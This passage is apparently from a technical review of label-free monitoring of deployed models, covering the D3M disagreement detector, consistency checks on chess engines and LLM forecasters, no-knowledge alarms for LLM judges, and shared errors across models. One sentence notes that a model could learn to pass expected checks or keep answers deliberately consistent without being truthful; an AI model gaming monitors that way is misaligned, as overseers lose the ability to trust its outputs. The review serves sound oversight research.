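Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three changes in data that were known to reduce accuracy. In the first test, they trained a model on patients from Cleveland and Hungary in the UCI Heart Disease dataset and applied it to patients from Switzerland and a veterans' hospital in Long Beach, where its accuracy fell 11 percentage points from 76%. The second test moved a model from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection meant to resemble it closely. Accuracy fell 13 points from 70%. The third test used Camelyon17, a dataset of lymph-node tissue images. A model trained to detect cancer in images from three hospitals lost 5 points of accuracy, from 94%, on images from another hospital.

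In each trial, a detector received 10, 20 or 50 unlabeled inputs from the changed data, with α at 10%. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the detector fired. The last three columns show results for two-sample tests of the inputs: the classifier and kernel tests described earlier, and the H-divergence, which compares estimates of the two distributions.

| Dataset | Inputs | D3M | Detectron | Classifier | Kernel | H-divergence |
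|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 38 ± 19 | 24 ± 4 | 15 ± 4 | 9 ± 3 | 15 ± 4 |
| | 20 | 25 ± 28 | 57 ± 5 | 51 ± 5 | 12 ± 3 | 26 ± 4 |
| | 50 | 69 ± 33 | 82 ± 4 | 98 ± 1 | 27 ± 4 | 37 ± 5 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 40 ± 10 | 37 ± 5 | 3 ± 2 | 24 ± 4 | 2 ± 1 |
| | 20 | 45 ± 10 | 54 ± 5 | 4 ± 2 | 10 ± 3 | 5 ± 2 |
| | 50 | 74 ± 12 | 83 ± 4 | 4 ± 2 | 5 ± 2 | 4 ± 2 |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 89 ± 20 | 97 ± 2 | 11 ± 3 | 42 ± 5 | 3 ± 2 |
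| | 20 | 93 ± 5 | 100 ± 0 | 59 ± 5 | 62 ± 5 | 7 ± 3 |
| | 50 | 99 ± 2 | 96 ± 2 | 59 ± 5 | 69 ± 5 | 23 ± 4 |

The best evidence for disagreement methods comes from the photographs. With 50 images, the three input tests fired less often than a detector that fires at random in 10% of trials, while both disagreement methods fired in most trials. A test based on the uncertainty of several independently trained networks fired in 68% of trials. The models' uncertainty apparently revealed a change that was very hard to find in the images themselves.

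On heart disease, the classifier test beat both disagreement methods with 50 patients, and D3M performed poorly. Its power fell from 38% to 25% when the batch grew from 10 to 20. The standard deviation was 28 points, so repeating the procedure with another random seed could give a very different result. The researchers call this variation a shortcoming, but it shrinks with larger batches. D3M raised an alarm in 93% of trials with 100 patients, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and in 99% with 200. On photographs, it did so in 91% of trials with a batch of 100 and 99% with 200, and on tissue images it did so every time with either size. Waiting for 200 patients may be acceptable on a busy ward, but it could take years for a rare disease.

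Detectron had higher power than D3M in six of the nine comparisons. It also looks far more consistent, but the figures after the ± signs are probably not comparable. Although the paper describes them all as standard deviations over ten runs, nearly all the figures for methods other than D3M match the uncertainty expected from 100 independent trials with a fixed chance of raising an alarm. For Detectron's 24%, for example, √(0.24 × 0.76 / 100) is 4 points. D3M's figures are much larger than this formula gives, possibly because only they include differences between separately trained models.

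Two choices in the experiments probably make D3M look better than it would in practice. The researchers chose its settings partly for their power on the harmful shifts, which a hospital could not do until it had identified such a shift. They also counted only runs whose false-alarm rate on separate reference data was below 10%, and continued until they had ten such runs. A hospital can check false alarms the same way, since the check requires only unlabeled data from a period when the model worked, but it should expect to reject some calibrations and start again.

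D3M's detection rate did not match how much accuracy the model lost. Accuracy fell least on the tissue images, but D3M detected that shift most often. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this was because the tissue model used features already learned from ImageNet. All three shifts reduced accuracy, so the table shows only how often D3M detects harmful shifts (its power), and a detector that flagged every shift, harmful or not, would also do well on it.

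### Harmless and harmful changes in hospital records

The hospital records described earlier, from a research program called GEMINI, can be used to test whether D3M ignores harmless changes. They cover more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, with about 900 features per patient, including laboratory results, age, sex and diagnoses. Each D3M test used a batch of 200 patients, with α set to 5%.

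In the test over time, the reference data came from the second half of 2017. Treatments, laboratory values and the mix of patients changed over the next four years, particularly during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the model's performance suffered little. Nguyen and colleagues report that D3M kept a low false-alarm rate throughout, while several tests that measure the distance between old and new inputs raised many alarms.

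In the test across ages, where the change in patients did harm the model's performance, the researchers mixed patients over 85 into the group aged 18 to 52. The death rate was 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older group. D3M raised an alarm more often as the share of older patients grew. The other methods also detected the change.

The test over time is the more informative of the two. Almost any monitor would detect a ward's patients changing from 30-year-olds to 90-year-olds, and a hospital could do it by calculating the average age. Avoiding false alarms through four years of real but harmless changes is harder, and D3M does this better than input tests. But the test covers only one harmless shift in one set of records. The researchers also classified the shift as harmless by its effect on AUROC, and a model can rank patients as well as before while overestimating every patient's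 risk.

### What the guarantee covers

The paper also proves that an idealized version of D3M, for yes-or-no questions, detects harmful shifts and rarely raises an alarm for harmless ones. For each batch, this version searches all models whose error on the reference data is below a set limit and finds the one that disagrees most with the monitored model. The proof assumes that the inputs in a batch are independent, that each input fully determines its right answer, and that the rule linking inputs to answers stays the same after deployment. The hospital task does not meet the second assumption, because two patients with identical records can have different outcomes.

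Under these assumptions, a rise in the monitored model's error implies that some good model disagrees with it more than before, because the true rule is one of the candidate models and each error is a disagreement with the true rule. But disagreement may also rise without a rise in error, if the alternatives are wrong on the new inputs while the monitored model is right.

The October 2025 version of Nguyen and colleagues' proof excludes this case by requiring disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the error allowed on the reference data and κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any set of inputs has changed. No real shift can meet this condition, because the inputs on which two models disagree are one such set, so their probability can't rise by more than κ. For example, if patients of an entirely new kind replace 10% of the old ones, disagreement can rise by at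 most 10 percentage points, but the condition requires at least 20.

The remaining guarantee is that D3M raises few false alarms when no good alternative model disagrees more than before. Some harmless shifts don't meet this condition, so experiments have to show whether D3M usually avoids false alarms during harmless shifts. The main evidence so far that it does comes from hospital records over time.

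The proof also shows that even the ideal version misses one kind of harmful shift. If good alternatives already disagree with the monitored model on many reference inputs, disagreement in deployment may be no higher than normal, and the alarm will have almost no power. This is more likely when the monitored model is inaccurate. Two models that are each wrong on 24% of inputs, the error rate of the heart disease model, can disagree on up to 48% of them. At the 6% error rate on the tissue images, they can disagree on at most 12%. This may partly explain why D3M did well on tissue and so unevenly on heart disease, although the photograph model had an even higher error rate of 30%.

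Unlike the ideal version of D3M, the practical version uses alternatives that are not good models. The researchers measured the training-data accuracy of the draw that disagreed most in each round. It was right 65% of the time on heart disease, compared with 76% for the main model on validation data, and 55% on photographs, compared with 70%. They compare D3M to a "miscalibrated balance scale" that adds the same error on both sides. This is a reasonable defense of the false-alarm rate on data like the reference data, because the threshold comes from equally poor alternatives. But the proof still doesn't apply to the practical version, and the researchers acknowledge that the extra disagreement may raise the threshold and hide harmful shifts.

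### How much randomness to add

D3M uses poor alternatives because better ones hardly disagree. When the researchers varied only the last layer and always took its most probable answer, the highest disagreement rate was about 5% on both familiar and harmful data. Picking answers at random according to their probabilities raised this rate to between 30% and 50% on familiar data. It was typically 5 to 10 points higher on harmful data, and the alarm depends on this difference.

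The temperature τ controls how random the answers are. Dividing the scores by a larger τ brings the probabilities closer together, so unlikely answers come up more often. Some randomness can help, but too much hides the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. At a very high temperature, each alternative answer to a yes-or-no question is close to a coin toss, so about half will differ from the main answer no matter who the patient is.

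When Nguyen and colleagues raised the temperature from 2 to 10 on the photographs, D3M's power fell from nearly 100% to 34%. Power fell sharply on all three datasets, while the false-alarm rate stayed roughly the same. This follows from the coin-toss argument, as long as calibration and deployment use the same temperature. In the main text, they warn that a high temperature can make D3M raise an alarm on everything, including familiar data, but that did not happen in these experiments. They recommend values between 1 and 5. A hospital can measure the false-alarm rate at each temperature on its reference data, but it can't measure power because it has no failures to test on.

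A more thorough approach is to make the whole network Bayesian, so that the alternative models can differ in every layer. On heart disease, such a network produced disagreement rates of about 30% on reference data without choosing answers at random. But each reference value took about 17 minutes to calculate, compared with about one second for D3M, and D3M uses 1,000 of them.

### When every model agrees

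Tuning cannot make disagreement reveal a failure when the right answers change but the inputs stay the same. Mortality models trained before the COVID-19 vaccines would all have learned the old risks, so they would keep agreeing while overestimating the new, lower ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore claim only that disagreement reveals deterioration caused by shifts in the inputs.

Models can also agree on unfamiliar inputs because they share a mistake. D3M is especially prone to this because all its alternatives use the same feature extractor, the part of the network that turns a record or image into the numbers the last layer uses. Suppose the extractor ignores a dye that the training hospitals never used. If a new hospital uses that dye to mark cancer cells, the last layer receives the same numbers for marked and unmarked cells, and no alternative can tell them apart. Separately trained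 models could have learned different features.

D3M also needs a last layer that its users can train. It can monitor a text classifier built on a language model's features, but not a language model that classifies texts by following a prompt. Someone who uses such a model through a company's website sees only its answers, so they have to look for signs of failure there.

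## Logical consistency checks

A *consistency check* compares a model's answers to related questions with a rule that the true answers must obey. It needs no labels, second model or access to the inside of the monitored model, so a user who sees only the answers can run it. Take the language model that reads a company's records and judges whether the company broke a given law. If it puts the probability at 70%, nobody may know for years how good that answer is. But if the user asks in a separate conversation how likely it is that the company complied, and the model answers 50%, at least one of the two answers is wrong, because the probabilities must add up to 100%.

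### A relation between inputs and a relation between answers

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put this idea in a general form. They wanted to find mistakes in models that are better at a task than any human who could judge them. Each check combines a relation *P* between inputs, which a person can verify, with a relation *Q* between answers. If *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the true answers to the inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the check is valid when

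*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⟹ *Q*(*y*₁, *y*₂, …)

Nobody has to know the true answers to see that this holds. If the inputs satisfy *P* but the model's outputs break *Q*, the outputs can't all be correct, though the check doesn't reveal which one is wrong. Some examples:

| Related inputs (*P*) | What the true answers must obey (*Q*) |
|---|---|
| An event and its negation | The probabilities add up to 1 |
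| Two wordings of one question | The answers are the same |
| A team wins the World Cup; the same team survives the group stage | The second is at least as likely as the first |
| The 100-meter world record in 2032 and in 2036 | The later record is no slower |
| A chess position, and the same position with the two players' pieces exchanged | The expected results correspond |

Software engineers have long tested programs this way when they can't tell what the correct output is, a method called metamorphic testing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) surveys its use with language models. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) applies it to hospital models. One of its checks adds ten years to a patient's age, leaves the rest of the record unchanged, and tests that the predicted risk doesn't fall by more than a small tolerance.

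The hospital rule comes from medical experience rather than logic, so a lower predicted risk for some older patients might be correct, for instance if doctors treat them differently. A violation of such a rule is therefore a reason to review the case, but it doesn't prove an error the way a violation of a strict rule does.

### Chess engines and early language models

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. It rates positions from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change that player's prospects. Rotating or reflecting the board should not change them either if there are no pawns and neither player can castle, because only pawn moves and castling depend on direction. The table shows how often the engine's rating changed by more than a given amount when it should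 have stayed the same.

| Check | Positions | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's own best move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging the players' pieces | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Severe failures were rare. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and put Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move, its estimate was 0%. Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm that searched for failures found up to nine times as many severe ones as random sampling, so a monitor that samples at random will miss many of a strong model's worst mistakes.

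The same researchers then asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, OpenAI's language models of the time, for forecasts. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2:

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewordings of one question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for successive years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

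The last check tests whether a model's probabilities for two events, and for each event given the other, satisfy P(*A* | *B*) P(*B*) = P(*B* | *A*) P(*A*). Because GPT-4 improved so little on it, Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks may still find errors after models have learned to pass simple ones. Their scoring exaggerates the contrast between complicated and simple checks. The score for this check is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 is enough to reach the 0.2 cutoff for a violation. The probabilities of an event and its negation reach that cutoff only when their sum is 0.2 away from 1. But tests on newer models support the suggestion.

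Improving on one check did not carry over to others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together, its violation rate fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negation but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on rewordings.

### The profit from incoherent probabilities

A monitor that uses several checks needs a common unit for their violations. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses the guaranteed profit that a trader could make by betting against the model. The idea goes back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who proved in 1937 that a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could produce all of them, if and only if no combination of bets at those odds guarantees a profit.

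Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and also 0.6 to its negation. At these probabilities, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens is priced at 60 cents, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A trader sells the model one of each for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the trader keeps 20 cents.

Paleka and colleagues use a slightly different market, in which the trader changes the model's probability from *p* to *p*′ and earns ln(*p*′/*p*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't. The trader's best plan here is to move both probabilities to 0.5. If the event happens, the first change loses 0.182 and the second gains 0.223, for a profit of 0.041. If it doesn't happen, the two amounts change places and the profit is the same. For an event with probability *p* whose negation has probability *q*, the guaranteed profit is

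*V* = −2 ln[√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)]

A check fails if the profit is 0.01 or more, which is about what a trader could make if a model gave an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. The measure is stricter for probabilities near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they yield a profit of 0.057, because predicting 1% instead of 11% is a more serious mistake than predicting 50% instead of 60%.

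### Does inconsistency go with error?

Paleka and colleagues tested whether less consistent forecasters are also less accurate. They collected questions from prediction sites and news articles, and they knew the outcomes but the models did not. They ran ten kinds of consistency check on forecasters based on eight language models from 2024, and compared the results with each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

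The best check was the rule P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*) = P(*A* and *B*). The profit a bettor could make from a model's violations of this rule correlated with the model's Brier score at 0.92 on questions from prediction sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. The negation check did much worse, at 0.60 and −0.36. With all ten checks combined, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49, only slightly higher than when the models' error rates on a general knowledge test were used instead (0.55 and 0.38). Much of the correlation may therefore exist just because better models do better at everything.

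In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. They gave 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, the past 60 daily returns of a stock and asked in separate sessions how likely the next return was to fall in each of several ranges. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 for one range, 0.3833 for the range next to it and 0.8167 for the two together, although the first two add up to 0.7833. Across models, the guaranteed profit from betting against such inconsistencies ranged from 0.2% to 20% of the amount staked. The ranking of models by this profit had a correlation of 0.91 with their ranking by Brier score.

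These results help a buyer choose between models, but a deployment alarm has to distinguish one model's good answers from its bad ones. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) provides the best evidence on that. One of its test questions is whether a textile factory will close, given conflicting reports from news sources with different track records. A model answers five questions in separate calls: how likely the closure is, how likely a certain newspaper is to be careful, how likely it is to be careless, and how likely the closure would be in each of those two cases. The last four answers imply a probability for the first. With the correct numbers, that probability is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

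For each of seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, errors tended to be larger when the gap between the direct answer and the implied one was larger (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). When the gap was more than 0.5 in log-odds (about 12 percentage points near 50%), the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1. Potash points out that this is partly arithmetic, since two numbers can't both be close to the truth if they are far from each other.

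The checks couldn't show which number to trust. When the gap was large, the implied probability was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash but in only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

### What newer models still get wrong

The simplest checks are becoming less useful for the best models. The seven models in Potash's test gave probabilities for a set of alternatives that typically added up to within 0.02 of 1, and *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites a finding that GPT-5 passes the negation check almost perfectly. The paper's own tests show that other systems still fail it. Li, He and Li gave models 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, and asked whether each label applied and whether it did not. For Jev, a model built to answer such questions with probabilities, the sum of the two answers differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. For the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B,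 whose probabilities were read from its next-word predictions, the average difference was 0.293, and the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

Stronger models still give inconsistent answers to harder questions. In Potash's test, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had average gaps of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, but some other models had much larger gaps, especially when the records used words such as "usually" instead of numbers and the claim had several parts. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur et al., 2026) found that a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search often broke basic rules across related questions about real events. The forecaster searches and reasons about each question separately, so it may find different evidence for an event than for its negation.

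A model's measured consistency depends on how the questions are asked. Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant remarks to the prompts of one model, GPT-OSS-120B, such as that the user had had coffee or that a phone battery was at 70%. Several of these remarks increased its incoherence significantly, some about tenfold. Putting all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence. A monitor should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions, as different users would. If the model sees them together, it can make its answers fit one another, and the check no longer measures its consistency in normal use.

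### No-knowledge alarms

Logical checks can also catch failures among several judges, such as the language models that companies often use to grade other models' work. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) describes an alarm that uses only counts of the judges' answers. The user sets an accuracy that every judge must reach. The alarm checks all possible answer keys and fires if no key would let every judge reach that accuracy, which means that at least one judge falls short whatever the right answers are. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends the method to three or more labels.

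Suppose two judges mark 100 answers as acceptable or not, and differ on 30. Exactly one judge is wrong on each of those 30, so they make at least 30 mistakes between them. At least one judge therefore makes 15 or more mistakes and is at most 85% accurate. If the user requires 90% accuracy from both, they can make at most 20 mistakes in total, so at least one judge falls short. For a required accuracy *a*, the alarm fires when the disagreement rate is above 2(1 − *a*).

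If the user sets a minimum accuracy for each label, the number of answers each judge accepts may be enough to trigger the alarm. Suppose one judge accepts 60 of 100 answers and the other accepts 20, and both must be right about at least 90% of the acceptable answers and 90% of the unacceptable ones. The second judge can have recognized at most 20 acceptable answers, so there can be no more than 22 if it meets the requirement. The first judge rejected 40 answers, so if it meets the requirement there can be no more than 44 unacceptable answers, which leaves at least 56 acceptable ones. These limits contradict each other, so at least one judge must miss the requirement, and the alarm fires. It would not fire if the requirement were 50%, because both judges could meet that if 30 answers were acceptable.

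The published demonstration on real data is mistaken. Two judges compare 25 pairs of chatbot answers and choose the first, the second or a tie, and Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that they can't both be more than 50% accurate on every label. But if one judge's answers were all correct, the other would, by the paper's own counts, be right on 3 of 4, 10 of 18 and 3 of 3, which is more than half for each label. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), a longer account, uses the same judges and puts the limit at 46%. That limit is also wrong, because both judges could reach two thirds on every label if the correct answers were 6 first, 15 second and 4 ties. The principle is sound, but the example provides no evidence that the alarm detects real failures.

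How often the alarm goes off depends on how much the judges' mistakes overlap. Two judges who are each wrong on 30 of 100 answers are well below a 90% accuracy requirement. But if 21 of those mistakes are the same, the judges differ on only 18 answers, too few to trigger the alarm. Without labels, nobody can observe the overlap directly, although some methods can put a lower limit on it. If the judges agree on every answer, logic alone can't rule out that both are perfect.

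The alarm also assumes that there is a correct answer. In the collection that the 25 comparisons came from, human experts agreed about 80% of the time, so in a typical pair at least one expert is at most about 90% accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that such a result may mean the question has no right answer, and suggests that anyone who builds an answer key from experts' votes should report this limit on accuracy.

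### Coherent and wrong

A consistency check tests whether a model's answers could all be true together, so a model can pass even when its answers are false. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the checks for negation and rewording. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, which is absurd but coherent.

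A consistency check can miss concept shift in more realistic models too. The mortality models built before the COVID-19 vaccines may overestimate everyone's risk and still pass the check because they give older patients higher risks than younger ones.

Even when inconsistency is correlated with error, most of the error may be in consistent answers. In Potash's test, GPT-6.1 Sol had a gap above 0.5 in only 2 of 130 cases. The published averages imply that just over half of its total error was in answers with a gap of at most 0.1, though some of that error only reflects how the model turned words into numbers. A monitor that flagged only the two cases with a gap above 0.5 would have found less than 3% of the total error.

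Making forecasts more consistent does not always make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrects its answers by trading against itself. Its answers became more consistent on the rules it used for these corrections, but not reliably more accurate. Yuan and colleagues compared two ways to remove every violation from GPT-5.1's forecasts. Moving the probabilities to a consistent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while having a language model reconcile them, without training it to do so, made the score 4% worse. Their own method, which trains a model to reconsider the reasoning behind related forecasts, left some violations but improved the score by 9.3%.

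Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. The total squared error is 0.52 whether or not the event happens. Changing both probabilities to 0.5 makes them consistent and reduces the error to 0.50, which is the most that logic alone can guarantee here. If the event happens, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would have an error of only 0.02, but a model needs knowledge of the world to arrive at them.

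A model can also learn to pass the checks it expects, or deliberately keep its answers consistent, without becoming more truthful.

### Turning a check into an alarm

The experiments measured models at a single point in time, not through a harmful change in deployment. To use consistency checks as an alarm, an operator has to choose the questions, decide how often to ask them and find out how many violations are normal.

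The questions should resemble the model's real work, and the rules should be ones it sometimes breaks. For the model that reads company records, the operator could ask whether a company broke a law and whether it complied, or whether it broke one law and whether it broke any of ten laws that include the first. Rules that involve conditional probabilities are probably better, because they tracked accuracy best in tests by Paleka and colleagues and exposed errors that simpler rules missed in Potash's tests. Someone also has to check that the questions are related in the way the rule requires. Paleka and colleagues had a language model write the question sets, then used a second pass to reject any that did not fit the rule, for example because a supposed negation had different conditions for coming true. Mistakes in the questions produce violations that don't reflect errors by the monitored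 model.

It makes sense to run these checks on two sets of questions, one fixed and one drawn from current inputs. The operator repeats the same questions in the fixed set, so a rise in violations there suggests that the model or its settings have changed. The current set can reveal trouble with new kinds of cases, but violations in it can also rise after harmless changes. If they rise only in the current set, the operator should first look at what users are now asking.

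The normal rate of violations has to be estimated from the model's own reference data. In Paleka and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from prediction sites, so an alarm that fired at every violation would have been useless for it. Some of the normal rate is noise. Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice and used the differences between its answers to estimate how large the violations would be if noise were the only cause. The actual violations were about five times as large. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate the effects of rewording from lasting incoherence. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had violations of the same average size, but GLM's mostly came and went with the wording, while much of Gemini's remained. Averaging answers across wordings would reduce the violations that depend on wording but not the lasting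 ones.

If 5% of checks normally fail and the operator runs 200 independent checks a day, an alarm set to go off at 19 or more failures would do so by chance on 0.6% of days, or about twice a year. If the failure rate doubled to 10%, the alarm would go off on 63% of days. To detect a smaller rise as quickly, the operator would need more checks.

At the prices Potash paid, 200 checks of five short questions each would cost about $2.50 a day with GPT-6.1 Sol and $11 with Claude Opus 5.5. Checking the company records would cost far more, because the model has to reread hundreds of pages for each question. An operator might check only a sample of companies, or only the answers that an expensive decision depends on.

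Some failures may leave consistency unchanged. Potash compared different wordings of the same question and found that wordings that led a model to reason for longer did not produce more consistent answers. A consistency check might therefore have missed the reduced reasoning setting that made Claude Code worse in March 2026, although Potash's short probability questions are very different from programming.

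When the alarm fires, it lists the questions on which the model gave contradictory answers. A lawyer reviewing the company records can start with those files, and should examine both answers in each pair because the first may be the mistake.

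## Mistakes that several models share

Suppose two language models read the same company records and both conclude that the company broke no law. Their agreement is reassuring only if the second model would probably have disagreed if the first had been wrong. If both miss the same kind of violation, neither a disagreement alarm nor a consistency check will flag it.

### How often two models accept the same false claim

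Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, start from claims that are in fact false. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of these claims that each model wrongly accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between the two models' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and positive if they tend to fall on the same claims. The share of false claims that both models accept, which Gorbett and colleagues call *false agreement*, is

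FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, their false agreement can be anywhere from 0.5% to 5% when the correlation is zero or positive:

| Correlation of errors | False claims that both accept | Share of the better model's mistakes that disagreement exposes |
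|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.28 | 2.3% | 53% |
| 0.69 | 5% | 0% |

In the last row, the weaker model makes every mistake that the better model makes. The correlation can't go higher at these error rates, because the weaker model makes twice as many mistakes and the better model gets half of those cases right. Both models are as accurate as in the first row, but the weaker model is now useless as a check on the better one.

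### The consistency floor

An operator can't use the formula without labels, since all its terms depend on knowing which claims are false, but can still detect some shared errors. Suppose both models are given two claims from Gorbett and colleagues, one at a time: that 61 is less than 72, and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both has accepted a false claim. If both models accept both claims, they have made the same mistake, and the operator can tell without knowing which claim is false. The share of pairs on which this happens is the *consistency floor*, a lower bound on false agreement.

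A model can also accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a *flip*. Its answers are then fully coherent. When both models flip the same pair, their answers differ from those of two correct models only in that the true and false claims are swapped.

In one example, two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. These pairs set the floor at 6%, because the models share an error whichever claim is false. In each of the other 4 pairs, at least one model has flipped, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. The other may have contradicted itself by accepting both. That proves it is wrong about one of them, but without labels, the error could be in the claim that only it accepted.

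Without further assumptions, no label-free method can improve on this floor. If the other claim in a pair were the true one, a correct agreement would be a shared flip, but the models' answers would be the same. For the same reason, the only guaranteed upper limit is the share of pairs in which both models accept the same claim, which would be reached if every such agreement were wrong.

The floor falls toward zero for models trained to be consistent. Such a model learns to accept one claim of each pair and reject the other, which removes the contradictions, but it can still accept the false claim and reject the true one. A floor near zero can therefore mean either that two models rarely make the same mistake or that they make it without contradicting themselves.

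### What 498 comparisons found

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used five datasets, which covered simple facts, popular misconceptions, yes-or-no questions about a passage, whether one text follows from another, and whether a film review is positive. Pairing the models on each dataset gave 498 combinations.

Each model's verdict on a claim was measured in two ways. The first used the model's output, the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the claim is true, with no reasoning beforehand. The second used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on labeled claims to read the verdict from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally. Two models might reach the same answer through different internal computations, in which case their activations would provide more independent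 evidence than their answers.

They didn't. The outputs were biased toward "Yes", so the researchers first adjusted them to accept as many claims as the probes did. Pairs of outputs then accepted 13.3% of false claims together, and pairs of probes 9.1%. Nearly all of this improvement came from accuracy. The chance term in the formula fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term hardly moved, from 4.0% to 3.7%. Disagreement between two probes exposed only 43% of the more accurate one's mistakes. (These figures are for a probe based on the average activations for true and false claims. A logistic regression probe gave similar results.)

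The floor's performance depended heavily on how the researchers read the verdict. The effect was clearest on the questions about passages:

| How the verdict is read | Shared errors that the floor reveals | Shared errors in which both flip |
|---|---|---|
| Output, unadjusted | 74% | 5% |
| Output, adjusted for the bias toward "Yes" | 33% | 29% |
| Probe trained on one claim of each pair | 20% | 50% |
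| Probe trained on both claims | 5% | 73% |

The bias partly explains the high figure in the first row, because a model that answers "Yes" too readily often accepts both claims. On simple facts, the probe trained on both claims did much better, and the floor revealed 77% of its shared errors.

An operator will mostly want to know what share of the claims that both outputs accept are false. For the median pair of models, after adjustment, this share was 8% to 37% on the passages, text pairs and reviews, depending on the dataset, while the provable floor was only 2% to 11%. For probes, the share was 5% to 22% and the floor was 0.5% to 5%. On simple facts, the share was below 3%.

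As with other consistency checks, badly written questions can produce misleading results. If both claims in a pair are true, two models that correctly accept both will seem to share an error.

### Searching the agreed claims

To find the shared errors that the floor misses, Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes accepted and ranked them by how suspicious they looked. The table gives each method's AUROC for ranking shared errors above correct agreements, where 0.5 is chance.

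| Detector | Labels it needs, besides those for the probes | AUROC, averages probe | AUROC, logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the same dataset | From the data being monitored | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Classifier trained on the other datasets | From elsewhere | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Certainty of the less certain probe | None | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| How unusual the activations are | None | 0.63 | 0.57 |

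The certainty score is the most useful of these for an operator who has no labels for current data. Among the 10% of claims the models agreed on with the lowest certainty, 23% were shared errors, compared with 10% in a random sample. Labels from other datasets were a poor substitute, because a classifier trained on them did worse than chance in 67 of the 428 combinations tested with the averages probe. Such a classifier can steer reviewers away from the errors.

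A classifier that used only the better model's activations was slightly better at finding shared errors than one that used both models' activations. A probe trained only to tell true claims from false ones, with labels from the same dataset, reached 0.90.

### How many independent judges a panel contains

Companies that use language models as judges often poll several and trust a large majority. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information such a panel holds. Suppose *k* judges make errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation φ. The variance of their average error is

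(σ² / *k*) × [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

For *n* independent judges it would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of judges:

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

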